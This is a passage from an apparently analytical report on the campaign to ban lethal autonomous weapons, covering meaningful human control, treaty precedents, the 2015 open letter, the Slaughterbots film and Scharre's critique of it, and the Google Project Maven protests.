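Asaro could answer that somebody at least decided to fire the shell at a particular place. His argument would then depend on how much a person must know and decide before each attack. Campaigners called this standard "meaningful human control". Wallach wrote that by 2016 nearly every state in the talks had adopted the phrase, though they disagreed about its meaning. Some thought an officer who specified a kill order before launching the weapon was in control, while others thought a person had to take part in selecting and killing each target as it happened.

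Noel Sharkey proposed a demanding standard for human control, which O'Connell sets out. The person in charge must understand the context of the specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off. Asaro had similarly argued in 2012 that someone with little training who approves a stream of targets on a screen under time pressure may be no better than an automaton. O'Connell concluded that Sharkey's conditions amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

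Requiring strong human control might also rule out weapons that armies already consider ordinary. Wallach imagined a four-legged robot carrying explosives to an enemy outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. Under strong human control, someone would have to check the target again before the explosion. Commanders often cannot do this with a cruise missile either, so states would insist on a definition that separated the robot from the missile.

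Governments could exploit this vagueness. In 2013 a minister said Britain had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention", according to a speaker at a later UK Parliament hearing. But Wallach reported that British diplomats used "autonomy" to mean something close to human abilities and regarded anything less as automated. Under that definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up much.

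### Earlier treaties

Supporters of a ban could point to several treaties as evidence that states sometimes give up weapons. The oldest is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After a Russian engineer designed a bullet that burst inside its victim, the country's diplomats feared an arms race. States agreed to ban exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and Russell notes that the ban still holds, at least approximately.

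At a meeting in late 2019, Russell and other specialists considered a similar limit for autonomous weapons. Requiring a minimum size and payload would prohibit swarms of small drones that hunt people but let states keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The major powers would find this easier to accept than a total ban, but agreeing to it would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill. Russell expected manufacturers to keep pressing for smaller weapons and a black market to develop.

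The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was the campaigners' favourite precedent, because states had banned the weapon before any army fielded it. Delegates mentioned it many times in Geneva in April 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The protocol shows that governments can act on a forecast, but a blinding laser is a single device, and doctors can recognise the injuries it causes. Wallach pointed out that autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

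At the close of the same meeting, the Washington think tank CNAS gave the diplomats a simpler reason for their difficulties. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) observed that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, so it was hard to picture what they were or how armies would use them. Lasers were almost as hard to observe in battle in 1995, but everyone knew what the proposed ban would cover.

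By contrast, armies had already used landmines on an enormous scale when most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. States had failed to agree on a prohibition under the CCW, so supporters negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it. By Wallach's count, 162 countries had committed to comply, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Simpson and Müller cited the treaty against the claim that states will always build any weapon that offers an advantage. They added that armies can give up a weapon more easily before they come to depend on it.

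Mines also closely resemble autonomous weapons technically, as Article 36 had argued in 2012, but the political comparison is weaker. Campaigners against landmines could speak for many thousands of injured people, while campaigners against autonomous weapons had to describe injuries that nobody had yet suffered.

Russell thought biological weapons were a better guide to how governments behave. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he believed they would reduce American security. This suggests a major power may accept a ban for selfish reasons. Russell made the same case about autonomous weapons to the American and British delegations, but he did not persuade them.

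### Air defences that already fire by themselves

Opponents of a ban also cited precedent. Arkin listed the Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun among the autonomous weapons that militaries already used, and concluded that "the horse is out of the barn." Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) made the same point about Patriot and the naval system Aegis, which count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. Countries that owned such systems were unlikely to support a treaty that might take them away.

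These systems show that governments will let a machine fire when people are too slow to respond. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, however, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three allied airmen. Soldiers were supervising the batteries both times, which is evidence that human supervisors do not reliably catch a machine's errors. Arkin's example of the Vincennes suggests that people make similar errors without a machine's help.

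However, armies kept the Patriot in service, presumably because it protected more people than it endangered. That is hard to conclude about a drone that targets people. Incoming missiles are fast and follow distinctive paths, and civilians are rarely in the sky over a battle, although the airliner shot down in 1988 is a terrible exception. In a town, almost everyone the drone's sensors detect may be a civilian.

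Most supporters of a ban therefore exempted air defences. Asaro said that the campaign was not trying to prohibit systems aimed mainly at missiles, and Wallach accepted that any treaty would need exceptions for them. Toby Walsh made the exemption depend on whether a weapon was offensive, writing in The Conversation, "We have nothing against defensive weapons." But that exemption could also cover weapons designed to shoot people. The sentry gun on the Korean border, which Walsh gave as an example of a robot that could already kill without human intervention, is arguably defensive. An exemption based on what a weapon targets, as Asaro suggested, would not cover it.

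### Stuart Russell in Geneva

In April 2015 the diplomats invited Russell to explain whether anyone could build the more worrying kind of weapon. He divided the task into four parts and described what engineers could already do in each.

An autonomous weapon needs a platform that moves. Quadcopters ranged from three centimetres to a metre across, and researchers had filmed them catching balls in mid-air and flying in formation through narrow windows. The weapon also needs to perceive its surroundings, and software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles on video, while robots could map the inside of a building. It needs to make tactical decisions, which programs were doing in multiplayer video games. It also needs something lethal to carry. Remotely piloted drones already carried missiles and machine guns, and Russell estimated that three grams of explosive would kill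 a person at close range.

He made the same argument in the journal Nature that May. The electronics magazine Elektor quoted him as saying that the existing components "just need to be combined". He considered a weapon easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas an army might be satisfied with a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time. If the army sent three such weapons and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed in about 99 per cent of attacks.

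Russell was surprised to find the campaigners less alarmed than the engineers about how soon autonomous weapons would arrive. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace laureates said the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". Britain's defence ministry thought some autonomy was probably achievable immediately in certain settings. But Asaro recalled in 2020 that when the campaign began seven years earlier, campaigners had expected armies to field the weapons in five to ten years.

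People probably disagreed partly because they were predicting different things. Human Rights Watch was writing about "fully autonomous weapons" in open environments, while a roboticist may have imagined a small drone that finds a person and explodes. Neither estimate covered when an army would choose to buy such weapons in large numbers.

The French and American academics Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, doubted that autonomous weapons were close. Existing software could recognise large objects such as tanks and radars, they wrote, but could not judge whether civilians were nearby. If people cannot tell from a photograph whether children are soldiers or playing at war, nobody can assemble the examples a machine would need to learn the difference.

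Noel Sharkey's complaint that the machines were too stupid is a good objection to anyone who promises a lawful autonomous weapon soon. But it was compatible with Russell's claim that the machines were nearly ready, because a weapon that cannot recognise a civilian can still kill one.

Russell argued, more speculatively, that a shipping container might hold a million tiny drones, and that a few people could launch them all because no drone would need its own operator. He hoped that warning of cheap weapons of mass destruction would appeal to the great powers' self-interest. Instead, he became popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

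### The open letter of July 2015

Russell and his allies decided that presentations to diplomats were not enough. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, they announced an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter, and Walsh handled questions from journalists.

The signatories argued mainly that if one major power developed autonomous weapons, others would follow in an arms race. Because the weapons needed no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them. The signatories also worried that weapons work would turn the public against AI. They did not discuss the accountability gap, dignity, or whether machines could distinguish civilians from combatants. In The Conversation, a researcher who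 refused to sign complained about these omissions and argued that AI specialists should work on such problems instead of keeping away from the military.

Ganascia and his colleagues criticised the letter in more detail. They asked how the weapons could become as cheap as rifles if only major powers could afford to develop them. But they admitted that others might easily copy the technology once it existed, which is roughly what the signatories feared. Their historical objection was stronger. The signatories had praised chemists for supporting the ban on chemical weapons, but chemists had developed the gases of the First World War, and public horror at the results had led to the ban. Ganascia and his colleagues were wrong, however, to claim that the Pentagon had already adopted a ten-year moratorium, since its 2012 directive did not rule out developing autonomous weapons.

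Published signature totals differ because people kept signing. Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported just over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people on 27 July 2015. Walsh soon put the number of researchers at more than 2,700. In 2018 Ganascia and his colleagues reported more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 others, while Amanda Sharkey reported nearly 4,000 researchers and more than 22,000 others. Russell's essay, written after the CCW talks failed in 2021, has the highest figures, 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

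The signatories disagreed about superintelligence. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Russell all feared that AI might escape human control. Walsh was sceptical, and argued in 2016 that the "singularity", a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, might never happen. They could all sign because the letter did not mention superintelligence. When the philosopher Jai Galliott objected that the real worry was sentient robots, Walsh replied that the call for a ban had nothing to do with sentience, and that "stupid AI" in a killer robot would be bad enough.

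## 2017 to 2018: Slaughterbots and what fiction did to the debate

The 2015 letter had drawn press coverage but had not led to negotiations, and Russell came to think that he and his allies were failing to explain what they were afraid of. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) about a meeting with a very senior official at the US Defense Department. Russell had come to discuss something else, but the official, who had consulted his experts, assured the visitors that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet.

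Stuart Russell decided that people needed to see the weapon he had in mind, and the resulting short film, *Slaughterbots*, came out in November 2017. Campaigners had insisted for years that autonomous weapons were not science fiction, but their campaign now had a science fiction film.

### The film and who paid for it

Russell wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. The film and effects company Space Digital turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the production. Russell thinks the title came from the production team too. He had wanted a word other than "drone", because American officials disliked anything that might bring their remotely piloted aircraft into the treaty talks.

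The film lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms company demonstrates on stage a tiny quadcopter that recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* describes his sales pitch, in which a bomber releases $25 million worth of the drones over a city. He says this is "enough to kill half a city" and adds, "The bad half." The buyer describes the enemy by age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity, and the swarm finds and kills people who match.

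In the other storyline, drones massacre members of the US Congress and then students in several countries. Near the end, two men release a swarm from a van, and it enters a university lecture hall. Nobody finds out who ordered the killings, but a newsreader says the search for a motive has turned to social media, where the victims had shared a video exposing corruption.

That last detail complicates the idea that critics accept the danger of autonomous weapons because a human deploys them. Somebody plainly chose to kill the students, but nobody can identify that person and hold them responsible. This differs from Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a machine decided, because here the machines do exactly what someone told them to do.

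Russell then appears on screen and says that the film is "more than just speculation" and shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", by which he meant much the same components he had described in Geneva in 2015. He told Crowder that within months a few good researchers could build a quadcopter that would fly into a building, find a particular person and give them a rose. A miniature, armed and mass-produced version would need a wartime crash project, which he guessed would take less than two years. These engineering claims don't establish that any government would order the weapons or that terrorists would get hold of them, and the plot depends on both.

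The film premiered in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during a CCW meeting. More than 70 countries were taking part, according to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). Perhaps because of the setting, some journalists thought the campaign had made the film. Xconomy, among other outlets, credited it to the campaign and did not mention the Future of Life Institute.

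The difference matters when comparing the two forecasts, because the institute that paid for *Slaughterbots* also warns that AI could cause human extinction. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the Future of Life Institute describes its work as reducing "global catastrophic and existential risk", particularly from AI. Some of its staff saw the two causes as connected. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre*, an episode of the institute's podcast, Perry (2020) asked how countries could ever manage the long-term dangers of AI if they could not agree that machines should not decide to kill. A post for effective altruists made the same connection in its title, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

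So a critic who judged warnings by who funded them had a reason to distrust *Slaughterbots*. But the film contains no superintelligence and no machine with aims of its own, so someone who thought the institute was wrong about extinction could still ask an engineer whether a small drone can recognise a face.

Russell also wanted the film to displace the Terminator, and he wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the press gradually began to use stills from *Slaughterbots* instead. This can only have been partly true at first, since in 2018 Carpenter and a colleague were still complaining about pictures of Terminators at the top of news articles on the UN talks. The film had more than 2 million views within six weeks, and by 2021 the institute claimed over 70 million. Russell says many of his colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's presentation was real, although every drone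 in it was computer-generated.

### The arithmetic of a swarm

Russell compared a swarm of autonomous weapons to Google. The swarm needs no pilots, just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. Once a machine can decide to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want." He therefore calls the drones weapons of mass destruction, even though each of them kills one person.

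He had imagined a million drones in one shipping container. At three grams each, their charges would weigh three tonnes, which one lorry could carry. A charge that small seems enough to kill. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model of a head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

A standard forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and can carry roughly 27 tonnes. If it held a million drones with no gaps between them, each could take up a cube about four centimetres across and weigh 27 grams, including its motors, battery, camera, computer and explosive. In 2017 an American research programme had a miniature aircraft that weighed slightly under 30 grams, but turbulence from its own flight destabilised it when it flew too close to a wall. Russell presented the container of a million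 drones as a speculative scenario, and that description seems right. A hundred thousand drones would fit much more easily and would still be a very dangerous weapon.

Russell's case for sending three drones after each person depends on the drones failing independently. If each drone fails 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so at least one succeeds in 99.2 per cent of attacks. He told Crowder that even a drone that worked half the time would be good enough, though an attacker would then need seven per person to get the same result.

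Independent failure is a strong assumption, because three identical drones run the same software and fly through the same weather to the same address. If the photograph of the target is out of date, all three may fail to recognise the person. A jammer or a closed shutter may also stop them all. Suppose each drone fails 20 per cent of the time, and half of those failures have a cause that stops every drone. Such shared causes then stop one attack in ten, however many drones the attacker sends. The table compares this case with others.

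| Assumption | Chance that one drone succeeds | Chance that at least one of three succeeds | Drones needed per person for a 99% chance | People a million drones could attack at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 80% | 99.2% | 3 | 333,000 |
| Less reliable drones, independent failures | 50% | 87.5% | 7 | 143,000 |
| Defences stop three-quarters of the drones that would have got through | 20% | 48.8% | 21 | 48,000 |
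| Half of all failures shared | 80% | 89.9% | Impossible | None |
| All failures shared | 80% | 80% | Impossible | None |

Shared faults matter most to an attacker who wants to assassinate a particular person, and less to one who wants to kill a large number of people and doesn't care which of them escape. If an attacker sends one drone after each of a million people, an 80 per cent success rate means 800,000 deaths on average, whether or not the failures are independent. Shared faults only make the death toll less predictable. If every failure came from a single software fault that grounded the entire swarm, the attacker would have an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 20 per cent chance of killing nobody.

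Defences damage Russell's claim more, because they reduce the average. Even if a defence stops only three-quarters of the drones, the attacker needs seven times as many to be nearly certain of killing each person.

The sales pitch in the film also depends on drones being as cheap as toys. Killing half the people in a city of a million with drones that work 80 per cent of the time would take 625,000 drones, so a budget of $25 million allows $40 for each, or less than $17 if the attacker sends three per target. Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, thought that building such weapons on a mass scale would be hugely expensive and beyond terrorists and most armies. Lee also pointed out that killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered 850,000 people in three months, mostly with machetes and garden tools, which shows that mass killing does not require new technology.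 But the genocide needed a great many willing participants, and Russell feared a weapon that would need only a few.

### Scharre's objections

The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons and was by then at the think tank CNAS. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of his article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Scharre wrote that its slick production hides leaps of logic and that the story is "very much science fiction".

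Scharre disputed assumptions about what people would do with the drone, not whether anyone could build it. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes the four assumptions: governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, there would be no effective defence, governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

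Russell argues that a mass-produced swarm, unlike a nuclear weapon, would leave no radioactive crater and spare valuable property. It could also kill ten people or a hundred thousand, so a war could grow steadily worse without anyone crossing an obvious line. A government planning to murder an ethnic or religious group might find this attractive. It is much less clear that ordinary armies would want such a swarm, since they mostly need to destroy vehicles, buildings and equipment, and three grams of explosive will not do that.

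Scharre said that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the micro-drones. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the small ones to fly through, and Scharre proposed countering this with more than one layer of defence. He added that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones. A commenter on the effective altruists' post thought that people under attack could mostly wait indoors for the batteries to run out, and that those who went outside could carry umbrellas or cricket bats.

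Russell had partly conceded the point before Scharre made it. When Crowder asked about the chief executive's boast that nothing can stop the drones, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" But he knew of no defence that worked against a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and engineers could probably protect the drones against electromagnetic pulses. Defenders could send up swarms of their own, but would need to keep them ready almost everywhere an attack might come.

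Both men have a point, because they are imagining different victims. Chicken wire will protect a barracks whose commander expects an attack, but it is little use to students walking to a lecture in peacetime. People who are too afraid to go outdoors have also already suffered serious harm.

On terrorists, Scharre distinguished between military weapons and homemade ones. He thought governments could keep military weapons secure, but he wrote that the technology for crude homemade versions was "already too ubiquitous to stop", so a treaty would not prevent them. He also doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are good at hitting their intended targets.

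Russell answered that a treaty could still limit the number of weapons. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, he told Crowder, but the treaty against them means that nobody mass-produces them, and chemical companies have to check who is placing a large order. Drone makers could make the same checks. He accepted that terrorists would be able to make autonomous weapons in small numbers, but said they might as well fly a few dozen drones by hand. They would need autonomy only to attack with tens of thousands of drones, and a large manufacturer would have to supply that many.

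This partly answers Scharre's objection, but it also changes what the film is a warning about. If terrorists cannot make a large swarm, they have to get one from a state or company that has already built it, so the whole scenario depends on the first assumption. Steve Wright, an academic at Leeds Beckett University who defended the film in the same article as Lee, came close to saying this. He expected a ban to limit stockpiles but not to rule out every terrorist attack, and he preferred to treat the film as a "wake-up call" rather than a realistic picture of the future. Lee doubted that governments would agree to any ban. He noted that in 1922 and 1923 they had declined to outlaw bombing from aircraft because they did not want to give up its advantages.

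Russell answered Scharre in January 2018 with three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They also said that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's view of bans, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Their claim is more modest than anything in the film. Plausibility is enough to justify a precaution, but it does not show that the film's massacres are likely.

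Scharre published a friendly reply at the beginning of February. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he observed that people can agree about what is technologically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on politics and how institutions react. As recent examples, he noted that within a few weeks attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected larger and more autonomous attacks of this kind, and eventually swarms. He did not expect armed groups to reach a scale at which it would be reasonable to call these "weapons of mass destruction".

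By February 2018, one of the film's most prominent critics agreed with its makers that engineers could build the drone. There was no such agreement about machines that might escape human control. Walsh, who sided with Russell about weapons, doubted that runaway machine intelligence would ever happen. This partly supports the view that a concrete mechanism made the danger of the weapons easier to accept. People could describe step by step how one drone kills one person, but they had to guess how governments, markets and terrorists might lead from there to the massacres in the film. Experts disagreed about that much as they disagree about extinction.

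Choussat (2026) still described small autonomous drones as potential weapons of mass destruction and wrote that the necessary technology "for the most part" already existed.

### "Another 25 or 30 years"

The angriest response came at the CCW meeting. After Russell's presentation, the Russian ambassador demanded to know why the delegates were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

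Both Scharre and the ambassador used the words "science fiction", but Scharre accepted the technology and doubted the politics, while the ambassador said the technology was decades away. Andrew Ng had said the same about evil AI, and many people still say it about extinction. The claim was also convenient for Russia. Russell had the impression that the Russians did not want the talks to advance and wanted to stay free to develop whatever weapons they liked. He told Crowder that people who said the weapons were decades away either did not know what they were talking about or did not believe it themselves.

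The forecast was weak even at the time. A Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu drone earlier that year, and Scharre, who had no wish to help the film, thought the technology existed. The ambassador may have meant that nobody would use drones in the numbers shown on screen until the 2040s, but that was no reason for the delegates to wait, since the campaign wanted a ban before the weapons were common.

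AI ethics critics who support a ban reject this objection when it is about weapons. They can still say that the ambassador was wrong on the facts and that people who doubt extinction are right, but to do so they have to argue about what the machines can do.

### Whether "killer robots" frightens people

Opponents of the campaign had long suspected that it was using films to scare the public. Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist, tested this in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018), which they summarised on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving an opinion on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If being reminded of *The Terminator* turns people against the weapons,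 the people who saw the list first should have been more hostile to them.

Across the whole sample, they were not. Nor did it make a significant difference whether the questions referred to "killer robots" or used more neutral language. Carpenter had already reported the same result about wording on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, after polling 1,000 Americans in 2013. Half of them read a question about "weapons" in dry military jargon, while the others read about "lethal robots". A further question compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons whatever the wording, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly. Young and Carpenter call the previous work an "earlier exploratory analysis", so the two results may not be independent. With 500 people in each group, a gap of about six percentage points could arise by chance, so a smaller effect could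 easily have gone undetected.

Young and Carpenter did find that people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that this tendency was stronger among those who answered the questions about films first. The first finding is hard to interpret because science fiction fans may also differ from other people in age, politics or knowledge of technology. The second is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

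None of this shows how fiction affects experts. The respondents were ordinary Americans, most of whom had probably given the subject little thought. AI researchers, campaigners and diplomats have heard the arguments many times, which might make them harder to influence. But many AI researchers may be heavy science-fiction viewers, the group in which Young and Carpenter found an effect. Young and Carpenter also asked about Hollywood productions, not *Slaughterbots*, which came with an explicit argument and a request to support a treaty. They measured opinions about weapons, so their results cannot show whether *The Terminator* makes people more or less inclined to believe in AI extinction scenarios.

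A different experiment suggests that hearing about the weapons' advantages does change minds. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found 48 per cent of respondents against autonomous weapons and 38 per cent in favour when he gave them no context. Support rose when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), his reply to Carpenter, treats this as normal, since political leaders often influence opinion by how they present an issue. Carpenter complained, also on Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had tested only the advantages, and not how people respond when they hear that the weapons might kill civilians or go out of control.

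Her criticism is fair, but the two sets of results are consistent. The weapon's name made little difference, less than information about what it would do. If that is also true of films, *Slaughterbots* had a better chance of persuading people than *The Terminator* did, because it showed how a particular weapon would work. Nobody seems to have tested this with the film itself.

### What critics of AI made of the film

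There is little evidence of how AI ethics critics received *Slaughterbots*, and no well-known reaction from Gebru or Bender. The closest evidence from 2017 comes from an Xconomy reporter who had asked AI experts what worried them. The reporter remarked that they did not mention machines turning against humanity, as in Hollywood films, and were more concerned about people using AI against each other. This is the combination of views this report seeks to explain, and the experts' reason for it was the role of the people who deploy AI. However, the experts are anonymous and may not have seen the film.

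Two people who doubted the more dramatic forecasts about AI helped to launch *Slaughterbots*. Cussins quotes Noel Sharkey on the urgent need for human control of every attack, and Toby Walsh on autonomous weapons as "weapons of terror". Neither mentions drones in shipping containers or half a city dead. Sharkey would have had some reason to be uneasy about the story, because he had argued for ten years that the machines were too stupid to tell a soldier from a child. Wright quotes him as saying that today's robots "have the intelligence of a fridge". The drones in the film can pick one student out of a crowded lecture hall. The film is frightening because the drones are so good at recognising people, and the customer decides that those people should die.

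The drones in *Slaughterbots* choose victims by their ethnicity or their online posts. People who studied surveillance and discrimination had already said a lot about software that sorts people in these ways, so in this respect the film was closer to the concerns of AI ethics critics than the older campaign had been.

In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue that the term "autonomous weapons" is so vague that people fill the gaps with stories. The collection includes a contribution from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and long-standing AI critic. Bächle and Bareis consider weapons completely beyond human control to be largely a conceptual possibility. They also point out that armed forces, like campaigners, use fiction, including invented scenarios and war games that help them make real decisions.

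The technology scholar Jutta Weber, another contributor to that collection, suggests in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary* that the film may be one of the most influential images of drones so far. Weber also questions whether drones can ever be autonomous in the sense of being free from human influence. Weber wants autonomous weapons banned and has welcomed *Slaughterbots* as a step away from Hollywood's conscious, evil superintelligence, which Weber thinks greatly exaggerates the power of the technology. The drones in the film are a collection of programs following criteria that people gave them. Weber is the clearest example of a scholar who rejected one fiction about AI and accepted the other. But the fiction Weber rejected was about conscious, malicious machines, and the usual argument for extinction doesn't require machines to have consciousness or malice.

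## 2018 to 2022: technology workers and AI ethics researchers join the campaign

Until 2018, most of the people campaigning against autonomous weapons came from disarmament groups, robotics or philosophy. That year, employees of technology companies began to object to doing work that armies might use to kill people, and researchers who studied bias and corporate power in AI supported them. By 2022, campaigners were describing killer robots as the extreme case of a problem that also affected exam grades, welfare payments and policing.

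### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to get software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage, so that human analysts would have less to watch. That September, Google signed a contract to help, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), but most of its staff learned of this only in February 2018. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that several senior engineers had already complained privately. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, then drew attention to the project in an internal post.

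Meredith Whittaker was one of the main organisers of the protest. She led Google's Open Research group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies AI's effects on society. She says she wrote the employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. She later became a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reproduces the letter, which had more than 3,000 signatures when it became public in April and eventually nearly 5,000. The employees asked Google to cancel Maven immediately and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with both.

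The employees did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. Maven labelled objects for people to examine, which makes it closer to targeting software than to a weapon that attacks by itself. A group of academics connected the protest to the campaign. By mid-May they had published ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, asking Google to drop Maven and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The first three signatories were Lucy Suchman, the information scholar Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro. By late June the letter had 1,179 signatories, including Noel Sharkey, Toby Walsh, Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford, a well-known scholar of AI's social effects.

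The academics predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review. The Pentagon reportedly planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones, and the academics thought it was "a short step" from there to letting drones kill without supervision. The plan was a reason to take the prediction seriously, but a government would still have had to decide that attacks didn't need a person's approval, and the academics offered no evidence that anyone had decided this.

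Google's managers told worried staff that Maven was defensive and held three meetings on the ethics of AI. On 1 June, Greene told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Later that month Google published principles ruling out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue, which fell short of the complete break with military technology that some employees wanted. In October Google declined to bid for another Pentagon contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the work would fit its principles and also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company.

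Pichai played down the employees' influence, saying "We don't run the company by referendum." Google revised the principles in February 2025, and more than 600 employees later signed a new letter against military uses of its AI, according to TechRadar.

The protesters knew who might misuse the technology, because their employer had already signed a contract with the Pentagon. Whittaker told Kowitt that people were starting to say, "I don't want to be complicit in this." Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, resigned because she thought the company was taking "several steps toward killer drones". She later spoke for technology workers at the CCW talks. This is good evidence that having a known human deployer mattered to these critics. They could also act on their objection unusually directly, by refusing to build the software.

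### The 2018 pledge

That July, Conn (2018) announced in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had pledged never to take part in or support "the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Bengio and Walsh. In its letter, ICRAC had asked Google to make the same promise in almost the same words.

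The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) repeats the earlier arguments about accountability and an arms race. It also warns that the weapons would be tools of oppression, "especially when linked to surveillance and data systems". Within months 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals had signed, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. By August 2026 the total was 5,218.

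A company could sign the pledge and still sell image-recognition software to an army if it did not consider the software part of an autonomous weapon. The pledge also has no way to check whether signatories have kept it. But it gave employees a specific question to ask their managers.

### Liz O'Sullivan's resignation

Liz O'Sullivan, who had joined the New York image-recognition company Clarifai in early 2017, was one of the people who asked that question. Her team collected and labelled pictures and tried to train models "with as little discriminatory bias as possible", as she told Angwin (2021). The models failed in ways nobody could explain, such as mistaking a baby for a bicycle.

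Some of O'Sullivan's colleagues then moved into a room with a blocked window and cameras in the ceiling, and stopped coming to lunch. The rest of the staff eventually learned that this group was working on Maven. O'Sullivan had thought autonomous weapons were a distant problem until she realised that engineers could already build crude ones.

On 16 January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's chief executive, asking whether the company's technology would go into weapons and urging him to sign the pledge. Zeiler had previously defended the work on Maven as consistent with Clarifai's mission of speeding up human progress. He answered her at a company meeting. According to Fortune (2019), he said Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, while O'Sullivan remembers him as "totally willing" to sell it. She resigned the next day. She then joined ICRAC, began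 advising the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and spoke at the UN.

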